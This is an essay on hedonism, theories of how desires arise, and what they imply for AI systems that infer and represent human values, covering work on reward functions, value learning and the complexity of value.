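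Mill's step from each person's happiness to everyone's has attracted almost as much criticism. Even if each person's happiness is a good to that person, the total may not be a good to any of them, and a crowd has no desires of its own. Mill explained in a letter of 1868 that he meant only that if A's, B's and C's happiness are each a good, their sum must be a good. This follows only if A's happiness is good without qualification, not merely good for A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Mill assumed morality is impartial, and so aims at everyone's happiness as prudence aims at one's own. That may well be true, but it is an assumption about morality that evidence about the origins of desire would not support.

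### Goodness as a feeling

The philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette derives value directly from feeling, without appealing to desire. In *The Feeling of Value* (2016) she defends analytic hedonism, the view that pleasant experience is good in itself by definition, just as bachelors are unmarried by definition.

In *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, Carlsmith reconstructs Rawlette's account of where the concept of goodness comes from. A child gets the concept of red from seeing red things, and the concept of goodness from the feeling that hot baths and biscuits have in common. "Good in itself" just means having that feeling. On this account, the child is mistaken when she later calls friendship and justice good in themselves, just as she would be if she supposed that the redness she experiences is on the surface of the tomato. If Rawlette is right, some facts about value can be observed. A boy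 with toothache can feel that something bad is happening to him, so he doesn't infer it.

Rawlette imagines a scientist listing every quality in human experience. After writing down the colours, sounds and smells, the scientist is left with two qualities that can only be accurately described as "good" and "bad". Describing these experiences therefore already involves evaluating them.

Moore argued against all such definitions that, whatever natural property someone picks, people can still sensibly ask whether things that have it are good, so "good" can't mean having that property. Rawlette replies that "Is pleasure good?" sounds like a real question because "good" often means good overall. A torturer's pleasure is as good as anyone else's as a feeling, but a tendency to enjoy torture is very bad for other people. She thinks that once we ask only about the feeling, we can no longer sensibly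 ask whether it is good. If someone sincerely said that pleasant feelings were bad in every way, we would suspect that he was using "pleasant" for some other feeling.

Perhaps we would, but this shows at most that pleasure is one of the things that are good in themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about every argument from how pleasure feels. To show that pleasure is the only such thing, Rawlette needs her definition to be exactly right, and then "knowledge is good in itself" would be as confused as "he is a married bachelor". Yet people understand the claim about knowledge and argue about whether it is true. She can say that they are projecting a feeling onto the world, as they do with colour, but someone who calls a verdict fair and good doesn't seem to be attributing pleasantness to it.

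### What a hot bath can teach

Carlsmith mainly criticizes a broader argument that he often hears from utilitarians. They say that people are directly acquainted with the goodness of pleasure, as they are with the look of red, but not with any other value. They conclude that we should believe in the value of pleasure and doubt the rest.

To test this, Carlsmith imagines a man called Wendell, who sees a neighbour drug a physicist and put her in an experience machine, although she has refused in writing to enter one. Wendell feels sure that this is wrong even if it makes her happier. When he sinks into a hot bath, he also feels sure that his pleasure is good. Why should he keep the second belief and give up the first?

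Non-naturalists think goodness is something over and above natural facts, including facts about how things feel. If they are right, Wendell is directly aware of the bath's pleasantness, which is a natural fact, but not of the further fact that pleasantness is worth promoting. If goodness belonged to something other than pleasantness, or didn't exist, the bath would feel the same and Wendell would be just as confident. Someone who thinks that nothing matters could agree with him about every detail of how the bath feels and still deny the hedonist's claim that the feeling is good.

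Naturalists think goodness is part of the natural world. Rawlette is a naturalist who defines goodness as pleasantness. If she is right, Wendell is acquainted with the goodness of his bath. But he has to accept her definition before he can conclude this, and he can't check the definition by experiencing the bath.

I think most readers will agree that Carlsmith is right about this, but hedonists have several replies. Rawlette's defenders can say that she never meant the bath example to prove the definition, which Carlsmith concedes. Her case depends on whether the definition makes the best sense of how people think about value. That is a fair defence, but it makes analytic hedonism one theory among others, with no special claim to truth.

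The definition also faces an objection. Carlsmith quotes the philosopher Bastian Stern, who cares a great deal whether suffering is really bad, but can't see why anyone should care about a property just because the word "good" picks it out. If "pain is bad" means only that pain is unpleasant, it tells a person who already knew that pain is unpleasant nothing new about what to do. Rawlette would answer that unpleasantness is not a neutral fact that people may or may not care about. She cites the surgeon Paul Brand, who made gloves and socks with pressure sensors to warn leprosy patients when they were damaging their numb hands and feet. The patients ignored the warnings. When Brand made the system hurt them on a part of the body that still had feeling, they switched it off. Pain evidently moves people in a way that mere information doesn't, but the dispute is about whether it also justifies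 what it moves them to do.

A hedonist who commented on Carlsmith's essay argued instead that other values reduce to pleasure. On this view, a woman who stays out of the experience machine does so because she takes pleasure in truth and would find it painful to commit herself to a lie. Another commenter asked why she would then turn down a machine that offers more pleasure overall. The hedonist is now defending inferential hedonism and faces all its difficulties with the evidence.

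Carlsmith himself gives the most interesting reply. If consciousness is something beyond the physical world, it is hard to see how it could affect what people say, so their reports of being conscious would seem to be true only by luck. Yet most people are quite sure that they are conscious. Whatever explains how they know this might also explain how they know about non-natural goodness. Carlsmith calls this the mystery view and takes it seriously. But it gives pleasure no advantage, because if Wendell has an unexplained ability to recognise that his bath was good, he might recognise in the same way that the kidnapping was wrong.

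Hedonists sometimes appeal to agreement. The philosopher Roger Crisp points out that hardly any serious thinker has denied that pain is bad, while the value of things like close relationships has long been disputed. One reply, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that most of these thinkers were men in societies that left the care of relationships to women, so their doubts may reflect their own circumstances more than the value of relationships. Also, being surer that pain is bad than that relationships are valuable is no reason to doubt the value of relationships, just as being surer that fire burns than that Australia exists is no reason to doubt that Australia exists.

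### From "bad for me" to "bad for others"

Even if people feel the badness of pain, each person feels only that of their own. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum sketches how morality might develop from such feelings. A child learns from frequent pleasures and pains to sort things into good and bad for her. She then forms the idea of what is good or bad for others through a mixture of empathy, generalisation and reflection, and thinks of it so often that the difference between spreading happiness and spreading misery seems obvious.

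This is plausible as psychology. Suppose a girl who has burned her hand sees her brother burn his. She winces (empathy), concludes that burns are bad for anyone who gets them (generalisation), and years later wonders why a burn should matter less because it happens to someone in another country (reflection). But the post is about how people come to care, and whether they are right to is a separate question.

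Empathy alone justifies very little. If Byrnes is right, the same circuit that makes a woman wince when her brother is burned would make her gloat over a rival's pain, and few people would think her gloating shows that the pain is good. Empathy can still help her understand what her brother's burn feels like.

She does better to generalise from her own case. She knows that burns hurt her, and her brother has the same sort of skin and makes the same sort of noise, so she has good reason to believe that his burn is bad for him. It doesn't follow that she has a reason to do anything about it. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued against hedonists that, since nobody feels other people's pain, a duty to relieve it looks like an extra axiom, and that once we accept this axiom, it may account for the duty by itself.

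That leaves reflection. She might reason that her own burn is bad because of how it feels, and her brother's feels the same, so his must be bad in the same way. An egoist can consistently answer that her pain gives her a reason to relieve it and his pain gives him a reason to relieve his. On Sayre-McCord's reading of Mill, the disagreement is about why she wants pleasure for herself. She has to admit that something good happens when her brother gets pleasure if she wants her own because it seems to her a good thing to have in the world, but not if she wants it only as hers.

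Rawlette thinks the experience of pain itself supports the impartial view. When she is in pain, it seems to her that anyone who can stop it ought to, not just she herself. I doubt that a feeling can be so specific about who should do what, and an egoist may report something different. Rawlette also says that the feeling contains no reference to any agent, which fits the egoist's account about as well as hers. She has a better argument, which draws on Derek Parfit's view that someone remains the same person over the years only through connections between their memories, beliefs and desires. A woman who has a tooth filled today spares pain to a later self who may share few of her present thoughts. She doesn't feel that later pain now, yet it gives her a reason to see the dentist. So her brother's pain can't fail to give her a reason merely because she doesn't feel it. The egoist has to say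 that the connections between her present and later selves make the difference, and it is not clear why they should.

So reflection can justify concern for others, or at least make egoism look arbitrary, but it relies on a premise about impartiality that doesn't come from the child's history. The same reasoning applies to more than pain, so it doesn't favour hedonism. If she hates being deceived, even when she would never find out, she can ask why it should matter less when someone deceives her brother.

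### What an origin can show

A girl might learn to love knowledge because her teacher gives her gold stars and finding things out feels good. At sixty, as an astronomer, she might badly want to know how galaxies formed, even though the answer will be of no use to anyone. Would her history show that knowledge is valuable only as a means to pleasure?

One version of the argument rests on the mistaken assumption that because knowledge began as a means, it must still be only a means. Allport and Mill both saw that this reasoning fails for desires, and it fails for value too. It would also imply that pleasure is merely a means to having descendants, which no hedonist believes, since sugar presumably tastes good because ancestors who enjoyed it ate more of it and left more children.

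A more careful version concerns the astronomer's belief that knowledge is good in itself. Knowledge has so often brought her pleasure that she would believe this whether or not it was true, so her belief is no evidence for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar argument about friendship and achievement, and questions whether there is any evidence that the pleasure they bring causes people to value them for themselves, let alone that it is the only cause. It also notes that pleasure tends to produce achievement, so an opponent could reverse the argument. Even a successful argument of this kind would only remove a reason for believing that knowledge is good in itself, without showing that the belief is false.

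A hedonist who uses this argument may also undermine the claim that pleasure is good. The philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2006 that natural selection has shaped people's values in general, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if these matched moral truths that didn't depend on what anyone valued. Creatures that didn't mind injury would have died out, so people would be convinced that pain is bad whether or not it was.

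Rawlette has a good reply to this, if her definition is right. Evolution explains why burns hurt, but not why hurting is bad. If burns had felt delightful, they would still have been dangerous, but the delight would have been good. For her, the badness of pain is in the feeling itself, so evolution could not have made pain feel bad without its being bad. She can therefore use evolution to debunk the love of knowledge without undermining the value of pleasure.

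But the argument now depends on the hedonist's definition of goodness. Without that definition, "pain is bad" is a belief with a history, just like "knowledge is good", and the argument casts doubt on both or neither. So the discovery that all desires grew from pleasure and pain would give ethical hedonism no independent support, and would persuade only those who already accepted the definition.

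The origin of a value can still matter, because learning it is a reason to re-examine the value, and some values will survive that better than others. When Mill's miser remembers why he first wanted money, he may find no other reason to value his coins. But the astronomer who remembers the gold stars can reconsider what she knows about galaxies and find it as worthwhile as ever.

### A longer list of goods

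Many philosophers think that several different things are good in themselves. William Frankena's list of candidates, in the 1973 edition of his textbook *Ethics*, includes pleasure and happiness, but also life, health, knowledge, beauty, virtue, friendship, justice, freedom, achievement, self-expression, security, adventure and a good reputation.

A hedonist will ask why things like friendship and knowledge are good, and answer that friends enjoy each other's company and that knowledge is satisfying and useful. But there seems to be no further answer to why pleasure is good, so the hedonist concludes that all these explanations end in pleasure. Pluralists disagree. They think friendship is good because of what it is, and that the pleasure it brings is a further good.

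Frankena doubted that knowledge or power would be worth anything to someone who took no satisfaction in it, but he didn't think satisfaction was all that mattered. Suppose two astronomers are equally satisfied all their lives, but one understands the galaxies and the other is entirely wrong about them. If the first life is even slightly better, satisfaction is not the only thing that makes a life good, though every good life may still need it.

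Critics usually complain that a pluralist has no principle for deciding what goes on the list, or how much friendship is worth a given amount of knowledge. Hedonists have a milder form of the second problem, because they need to weigh a short, intense pleasure against a long, gentle one, and Mill added differences of quality. The first problem is more serious, because Frankena's list looks rather like the psychologists' lists of basic motives, with knowledge in place of curiosity and friendship in place of affiliation. A sceptic will say that he just wrote down what human beings are built to want. Someone who agrees with Mill, as Sayre-McCord reads him, will reply that what human beings want is the kind of evidence we should expect to have about what is valuable.

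### Getting what one wants

The desire-satisfaction account avoids lists, at least for the narrower question of what makes a life go well for the person who lives it. On this account, a person is better off to the extent that she gets what she wants, whatever it is and however she came to want it. She needn't feel anything when she gets it. If the violinist's love of music grew out of hugs, playing well is still good for her, because she wants it now.

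Heathwood (2019) describes some awkward consequences of the simple version in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* Suppose two friends both crave the last slice of pizza, and one says she is full and lets the other have it. She keeps craving it all evening but would make the same choice again. She got what she most wanted, so the simple version implies that she did best for herself, when in fact she made a small sacrifice. Similarly, a smoker who quits might crave cigarettes all day for a month. The month is horrible, even though at every moment he gets what he most wants, which is not to smoke.

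Heathwood also uses a case from Parfit. Someone injects you with a drug that gives no pleasure but makes you wake every morning with an overwhelming desire for another dose, which you can always have. You now satisfy one more strong desire every day, but it is hard to believe that this has improved your life.

Heathwood doubts the natural response, which is to count only ultimate desires. A father may long to see top marks on his son's school report only as a means to something else, but it still seems good for him when they arrive. The restriction also wouldn't help with the drug, because the addict may want his dose for its own sake.

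To solve this, Heathwood distinguishes two senses of "want". A person can want something in the sense that she is disposed to try to get it, or in the sense that she is genuinely attracted to it. The generous friend was disposed to give up the pizza, but it was the pizza that attracted her. The smoker was disposed to abstain, but abstaining didn't appeal to him. Heathwood argues that only getting what attracts us makes us better off.

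This is an improvement, and it fits the finding that the brain can produce a powerful urge for something a person hardly likes. It may also make well-being depend partly on feeling again. If being attracted to a thing partly consists in enjoying the thought of it, then satisfying an urge that involves no pleasure does nothing for a person's well-being. Hedonists could count that as partial support for their view. But the violinist enjoys the thought of the music going well, and on Heathwood's account she is better off only if it does.

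## What follows for modelling human values

On Heathwood's account, someone who wants to benefit the violinist should help her get what genuinely attracts her, so he first has to find out what that is. A friend choosing a present and an engineer building a robot to look after her house both have this problem. They could watch what she does and look for patterns, or start from a short list of basic drives and try to work out her other desires from those.

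### The tin of anchovies

Behaviour is hard to interpret because an action depends on both a want and a belief, so an observer can nearly always explain the same action by a different want if he also assumes a different belief. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) illustrates this with a man called Ben, who takes a tin of anchovies from a supermarket shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label.

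It helps to know something about Ben already. Suppose he hates anchovies and wants them on only 2 of every 100 trips to buy tinned fish, when a guest has asked for them. On the other 98 trips he wants tuna, but about 5 times he carelessly picks up anchovies. So he picks up anchovies on about 7 trips in 100, and about 5 of those are mistakes. An observer who knew this and saw him pick up anchovies would guess that he had the wrong tin.

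A bigger problem is that people never get the chance to show most of what they care about. De Font-Reaulx doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one. Music services predict what people will like from the tastes of similar listeners, but this method needs many similar cases, and there are none for a new technology or an unprecedented disaster. Yet de Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because he can infer this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as good health.

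He therefore proposes that programs should infer people's values from their other values as well as from their actions. In his example, Miriam gets vaccinated because she doesn't want flu. His formula is roughly

value of an outcome = its value in itself + the difference it makes to other outcomes she cares about

Suppose flu is worth −100 to Miriam, and she believes the vaccine will cut her chance of catching it from 10% to 4%. Her expected loss falls from 10 to 4, so the vaccine is worth 6 to her, or 5 after subtracting 1 for a sore arm. Then she hears that this year's vaccine doesn't work against the strain going round. Her risk is now 10% either way, and the injection is worth −1. Someone who had recorded only that Miriam values vaccination at 5, and not why, would still book her an appointment.

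De Font-Reaulx thinks researchers have neglected this because they describe values with utility functions, which give each outcome a number but leave out why the person values it. They also tend to treat whatever a person chooses as rewarding in itself. By that reasoning, the young violinist found the click of her violin case rewarding in itself, when she valued it only because it predicted a hug.

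His method works best when nearly everyone shares the basic value and the relevant belief, as with scorpions. It doesn't help predict whether Macron's cousin likes Bach. It can also mislead when a derived desire has become ultimate. An observer who knew that the violinist first practised for praise might wrongly predict that she would give up when the praise stopped.

### Values or mistakes

The AI safety researchers Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a more discouraging result. They divide a person into a reward function and a "planner", which is whatever turns wants into actions, including all the person's biases and blunders. Suppose an observer knows exactly what Ben would do in every possible situation. Any reward function at all is still consistent with this behaviour, given a suitable planner. For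 example:

- Ben wants nothing, and his planner makes him behave as he does anyway.
- At each moment, Ben wants to do exactly what he does, and he always succeeds.
- At each moment, Ben wants to avoid doing what he does, and he always fails.

Scientists usually deal with silly explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and proved that these three are about as simple as any explanation of Ben's behaviour can be. Any program that describes his wants and his planner can also work out what he will do, and a few more lines of code turn a description of what he does into any of the three.

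They also proved that the sensible explanation has an equally simple opposite. Suppose the sensible explanation is that Ben likes tuna and is a little careless. A programmer can put a minus sign in front of all his wants and another in his planner. This second Ben hates everything the first Ben likes but pursues it anyway, so he behaves exactly the same way.

The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation could be written as a single character. The researchers argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the silly ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and the explanation has to include that difference. But even without that argument, an observer can't use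 simplicity to tell whether Ben loves tuna or hates it.

People still manage to understand each other, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. A short list of primitives could supply some of these assumptions. An observer who assumes that pain is bad for Ben, and that food is good for him when he is hungry, can reject the interpretation of Ben with the minus signs.

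But primitives don't settle every case. When a Parkinson's patient craves L-DOPA without liking it more, an observer still has to decide whether the craving is one of the patient's values or a fault in how the patient pursues them.

### Starting with mammals

Sarma and Hay suggest giving an AI system a first guess about human values and letting it improve the guess by observation. They divide human values into three parts: human intelligence, thousands of years of culture, and the values that people share with other mammals. The first guess would come from the mammalian part, for which they use Panksepp's seven emotional systems.

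One of their examples is a household robot that works out that the family pet is nutritious and serves it for dinner. Suppose such a robot has to determine whether a family loves its dog or is raising it for meat, and each observation, such as a child stroking the dog, is twice as likely if the family loves it. If the robot starts with even odds, it needs seven such observations to reach odds of 128 to 1. If it starts with odds of 16 to 1, because its designers told it that mammals form attachments, it needs only three. The same assumption would slow it down on a farm where the family really was raising the animal for meat. It would then need eleven equally strong observations to reach odds of 128 to 1 in favour of meat.

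Sarma and Hay hope that many conflicts between people are about means rather than ends, though they don't claim that human values are just mammalian ones. In their example, one friend wants Indian food and the other wants Italian, but the first is after something spicy and the second is after noodles, so both are happy with Thai. This works because each friend's choice was instrumental. If the first friend loves Indian food for its own sake, they still disagree about where to eat. Sarma and Hay suggest testing their idea by comparing the goals that a program infers from videos of people with those it infers from videos of other mammals.

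### Status without pleasure

We could have a correct list of primitives and still not know what a particular adult now wants for its own sake. Suppose an architect has spent thirty years competing for prizes. One model of her values is that she wants status for itself, and another is that she wants it only for the pleasure it brings. Suppose also that each unit of status has always brought her one unit of pleasure, and that the first model assigns 10 points to each unit of status while the second assigns 10 points to each unit of pleasure.

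| Offer | Status | Pleasure | Value if she wants status | Value if she wants pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small prize | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Big prize | 5 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| Pill that feels like winning the big prize | 0 | 5 | 0 | 50 |
| Big prize that she knows won't please her | 5 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

If each offer requires time and trouble worth 30, both models predict that she will ignore small prizes and compete for big ones. Another thirty years of such choices wouldn't help an observer choose between the models, because their predictions differ only for the last two offers, which she has never had.

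Her response to the pill would be informative but not decisive, since she might refuse it only because she distrusts pills. A refusal also wouldn't count against reinforcement hedonism, which is compatible with her wanting status for its own sake.

If she wants status for itself, an assistant built on the pleasure model could still serve her well for years, because helping her win prizes would be the best way to please her. The mistake would show only once the assistant could give her the pill instead.

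### The complexity of value

In *Complexity of value*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that a machine designed only to maximize happiness might give people a little more freedom if it could make only small changes, because freedom makes them happier. A very powerful machine would have better ways to produce happiness, such as filling the world with brains set to maximum bliss, and would have no reason to provide freedom. To test whether people want one thing only as a means to another, he suggests looking for a more effective means to the same end. Attempts to reduce the items on Frankena's list to one another often fail this test.

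This is the experience machine on a larger scale. A convinced ethical hedonist could reply that a world full of blissful brains would be an excellent outcome, but an engineer who wants to serve people's actual values can't ignore that many people would be horrified by it.

Yudkowsky claims that what people value consists of many independent facts, that no simple principle can replace them, and that leaving out a small part can ruin the result. If a machine's description of a good life left out only the requirement that the person living it be conscious, the machine might build a world full of apparent achievement and friendship with nobody there to enjoy them.

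His essay *Thou Art Godshatter* explains why evolution would leave people with many separate goals. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies, but until recently no animal could have understood this aim, let alone worked out how to achieve it. Selection therefore made more immediate things rewarding, such as sweet food, sex and helping siblings. When people became able to reason about the future, they used this ability to get those rewards, which is why they invented contraception. Singh's simulations support this explanation, since the simulated animals did better when they disliked thirst as well as hunger.

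That is a good reason to expect several primitives, but it doesn't show that there are hundreds. Yudkowsky also argues that human values are unlikely to have a short description, because hardly any long strings of data have one. But this is true of strings chosen at random, and human values are not random. The first million digits of pi look random, yet a short program can print them. Human values may also have a short description if twenty drives and a way of learning produce everything an adult cares about.

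### A short list and a long history

Many of the theories of how drives attach to learned ideas imply that a few drives can generate complex values, and de Font-Reaulx says that human values are not irreducibly complex. But unlike a program that prints pi, which needs no input, a way of learning depends on experience. Suppose a childhood contains a thousand occasions that could each go one of two ways, such as a teacher praising a drawing or failing to notice it. Two children with identical drives could then each have any of 2^1000 childhoods, a number with 302 digits. Many of these would produce much the same adult, but nobody could predict from the drives alone which child will love Bach.

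Turner's example of the man who has never taken cocaine implies that modellers can misjudge a person's values if they study the reward circuits separately from the rest of the brain. A reader made this point in a discussion of *Human preferences as RL critic values*, an essay arguing that people's preferences are mostly learned estimates of future reward. Someone who studied the reader this way, the reader said, would wrongly conclude that the reader valued heroin. The reader and the essay's author disagreed about where the brain stores the information these circuits lack, but both thought a person has to learn it.

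How rewarding something is can also depend on past rewards. According to the same essay, four food pellets produce a large dopamine response in an animal that has never had more than four at once, but a much smaller one in an animal that has recently had ten.

Yudkowsky considered whether a short program could find human values by simulating the evolution of one intelligent species after another until it found one like ours. He objected that this would take an unrealistic amount of computing power and would mean creating and discarding billions of intelligent species. Nobody can replay the violinist's childhood either, but an observer can learn a good deal from the adult she became. Yudkowsky's thesis applies to a program that gets no further information from people once its designers have finished it, not to one that keeps asking people what they want. He therefore disagrees with de Font-Reaulx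 less than it seems, because de Font-Reaulx's method also starts from values that people have revealed.

### What one number can express

Once engineers know what someone values, they have to write it down in a form a program can use. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that a single number, called a reward, is enough. According to his reward hypothesis, everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of this reward over time.

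Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that this fails for some goals if the reward depends only on the present situation and action. Suppose a man wants his robot to serve tea at one meal and coffee at the other, and doesn't mind which comes first. The robot gets a reward at breakfast and another at supper, each depending on what it serves then, and the two add up to the day's score. Whatever the rewards are, tea then coffee and coffee then tea have the same combined score as tea twice and coffee twice. If the two orders he likes score 10 each, the two he dislikes score 20 between them, so at least one of those must score 10 or more, and no set of rewards will make the robot avoid both.

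Such goals are not rare. When Abel and colleagues generated random goals in small artificial worlds, nearly every setting had some goals with no suitable reward. They also found an efficient method that produces a suitable reward if one exists and reports if none does. But a goal can have a suitable reward in each of two worlds without any single reward working in both, so a designer may need to know where the robot will operate.

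The man with the robot can solve his problem by letting the reward at supper depend on what he had at breakfast. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when a reward without such a memory is enough. They allow it to come with a discount on later rewards, and the discount can vary with what has just happened. A person's preferences fit such a reward if and only if they meet five conditions:

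- She can compare any two prospects, even if she is indifferent between them.
- Her preferences don't go round in a circle.
- If she prefers an apple to a banana, she also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate.
- If she prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate, some gamble between an apple and chocolate is exactly as good to her as a banana.
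- Putting the same event before two possible futures may shrink the difference between them, but never reverses her preference.

The first condition fails if someone can't compare justice with mercy at all, which is different from finding them equally good. The fourth fails if a mother would not accept even the tiniest risk to her child for a coffee, though mothers do accept a small risk when they drive to cafés with children in the car.

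The third condition rules out some ordinary goals. Suppose the owner of a self-driving taxi wants as many trips as possible, provided that the average risk stays below 2. Driving slowly gives 10 trips at a risk of 1, and driving fast gives 20 trips at a risk of 3, so she chooses slow. Now suppose there is an even chance that the taxi will spend the day in the garage. Slow driving averages 5 trips at a risk of 0.5, and fast driving averages 10 trips at a risk of 1.5. Both are now within the limit, so she chooses fast. Subtracting a penalty for risk can't reproduce these choices, because any penalty over 5 trips per unit of risk favours slow driving in both cases, and any smaller penalty favours fast driving in both.

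Bowling and colleagues point out that people's irrational choices don't refute the reward hypothesis, because a person can have consistent goals and pursue them badly. But goals are harder to infer when people pursue them badly, since an observer has to decide which choices to ignore.

Their result also matters for hedonism. One number can represent a person's choices even if she wants several things, though people sometimes take it as a sign that she wants only one. If the violinist wants music, friendship and honesty each for its own sake and trades them off consistently, a single reward can represent her preferences. Someone who wants only pleasure, however, may have preferences that a single reward can't represent. Suppose she would rather have an hour of pain followed by an hour of pleasure than the reverse, and pleasure scores 10 and pain −10. Discounting can only shrink whichever comes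 second, so the total is at most 0 with the pain first and at least 0 with the pleasure first. No discount makes the order she prefers score higher.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function can express only goals whose parts a person can compare and measure on a common scale. Designers can use several rewards instead of one. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), Miura proves that several rewards can always pick out the behaviours a designer finds acceptable, as long as the behaviours don't involve chance. The man with the robot could keep separate counts of teas and coffees and require at least one of each. But when he can't have everything he wants, he still needs a rule to decide which count matters more.

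### A robot with seven values

In *Bridging Values and Behavior* (April 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested a program that runs a simulated household without instructions, choosing its own goals based on a list of values. They started with Schwartz's ten but dropped power, tradition and universalism, which they thought irrelevant to the daily life of someone alone at home. They split security into bodily health and a tidy house, merged benevolence and conformity into "stewardship", and replaced self-direction with "enrichment", the satisfaction of doing everyday things well. They kept hedonism, achievement and stimulation, which made seven values in all.

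Each simulated personality is a set of seven weights. A language model proposes goals that should score well on the weighted sum, then criticises and revises them. A conventional planning program then works out the steps. When a simulated achiever was exhausted, it went to bed first and pursued achievement later.

The researchers compared their program with four other designs, using five personalities that each started either rested or exhausted. The program gained 17.08 points of value on average, while the best rival, which acts on simulated desires, gained 11.91. It also used about 16 kinds of action, compared with fewer than 11 for any rival. But it was no better at showing its assigned personality. When a language model tried to infer the weights from its behaviour, the program scored 0.80 for agreement, and the best rival scored 0.81.

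A language model also awarded the points for value. The researchers found that its judgements largely agreed with those of 13 people, which is some reassurance. The program scored slightly higher, 18.30, without the part that revises its plans as it goes. But scores varied so much that this difference may mean little.

The experiment shows that a short list of values can produce varied and fairly sensible behaviour in a simulated house. It doesn't show that people have these values, because the researchers chose the list to suit the house and judged the program by it. A man who lives alone may still say grace before dinner, but the program's list doesn't include a value of tradition that would lead it to do so. The program also adds its values up on a single scale, so a strict limit like the taxi owner's would need a separate rule.

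### Values in layers

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that no realistic utility function can capture human values. He describes these values as layers of what the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors, mechanisms that reject a bad action before it can kill the animal. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Pain makes it pull away from a thorn, and a later mechanism lets it recognise the bush and avoid the pain. In people, ideas and social norms form further layers. Each mechanism deals with its own part of the problem, and Heylighen claims that evolution never combined them into a single score.

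He also argues that everyday life offers too many possibilities for anyone to calculate how good they all are. A chess player has about 30 moves to choose from at each turn, so a game of 60 turns could go in about 4 × 10^88 ways, more than there are particles in the universe. Everyday life has far more possibilities than chess.

This shows that nobody can find the best action by checking every possibility, but it doesn't rule out writing down a utility function. The aim of chess can be stated in one sentence, even though choosing a move is hard. Rats that trade sugar water against brain stimulation also seem to compare at least some of their wants on a common scale. And if a person's choices met Bowling's conditions, a single number could represent them even if no part of her brain calculated it.

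Heylighen's shopping example is a better argument. A buyer may care about a product's price, safety, beauty, reliability and effect on the environment, among many other things. She can't say exactly how much each matters, and many of her criteria occur to her only when a product fails to meet them. So even if a suitable function exists, she may be unable to describe it. He thinks language models avoid this problem by learning values from enormous amounts of text, so nobody has to list them. That could help a program identify what people generally care about, but a particular buyer may still want something unusual.

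### Choosing a level of detail

For some purposes, a modeller needs to know very little about how a person's desires are organised. A utility function fitted to the violinist's past ticket purchases is enough for a concert hall to predict whether she will buy one next month, even though it leaves out her reasons.

A person's reasons for acting matter when circumstances change. Suppose a musician injures her hand and can no longer play. If she played for the music, she may take up teaching or conducting, but if she played for the applause, she may turn to acting. To predict her choice, a modeller needs to know her present ends and what she believes will achieve them.

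Primitives are most useful when the modeller knows almost nothing about the person. A nurse can safely assume that an unconscious stranger doesn't want to be in pain, and a government planning for an unprecedented disaster can assume that people will want food, safety and news of their families. Primitives can also help a parent or teacher predict what a child will come to love, but they also need to know how children learn and what this child has experienced.

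Someone who wants to serve an adult should start with what she wants now, and keep asking her. A robot that knew only that the violinist's love of music grew out of hugs might interrupt her practice to hug her. But it helps to know which of her wants depend on other wants. De Font-Reaulx describes a person who wants to smoke only because he wrongly believes that it will hardly affect his health, and asks whether a machine should help him smoke. A machine that knew why he wanted to smoke could tell him about the risks, then ask whether he still wanted a cigarette.
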